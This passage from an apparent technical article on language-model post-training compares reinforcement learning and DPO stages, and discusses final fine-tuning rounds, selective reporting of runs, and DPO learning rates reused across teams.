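| All three stages | 74.1 |

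Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it, so the two stages mostly taught the model different things. On IFEval, reinforcement learning alone reached 82.8 percent and DPO alone reached 75.9 percent. A developer who cares mainly about how well a model follows precise instructions would therefore have less reason to keep the DPO stage.

Plain fine-tuning can also be the last stage of training. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers evaluated models of up to 375 billion parameters after reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned them to close the gaps they had found. This last round was substantial, with 330 billion tokens for the largest model.

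### Unpublished runs and inherited settings

Technical reports usually describe the recipe that worked, but the Tulu team's full list of eleven runs, two of them with PPO, includes settings that made the model worse. Most teams also pick their final checkpoint by its benchmark scores, so a typical run probably regresses more than the checkpoints they report.

Developers also change data and method together. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 used different preference losses, but both paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so similar results may come from the pairs. Without a run that changes only the loss, readers can't separate its effect from that of the data.

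Some of the agreement on low learning rates comes from copying. The first OLMo team took its DPO settings from an earlier paper. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behavior, reused Olmo 3's β of 5 and learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for different models. Reuse shows that the settings are usable, but not that higher rates would fail. The inherited rates were too low for OLMo 2, and its developers discovered this only because they ran a sweep.
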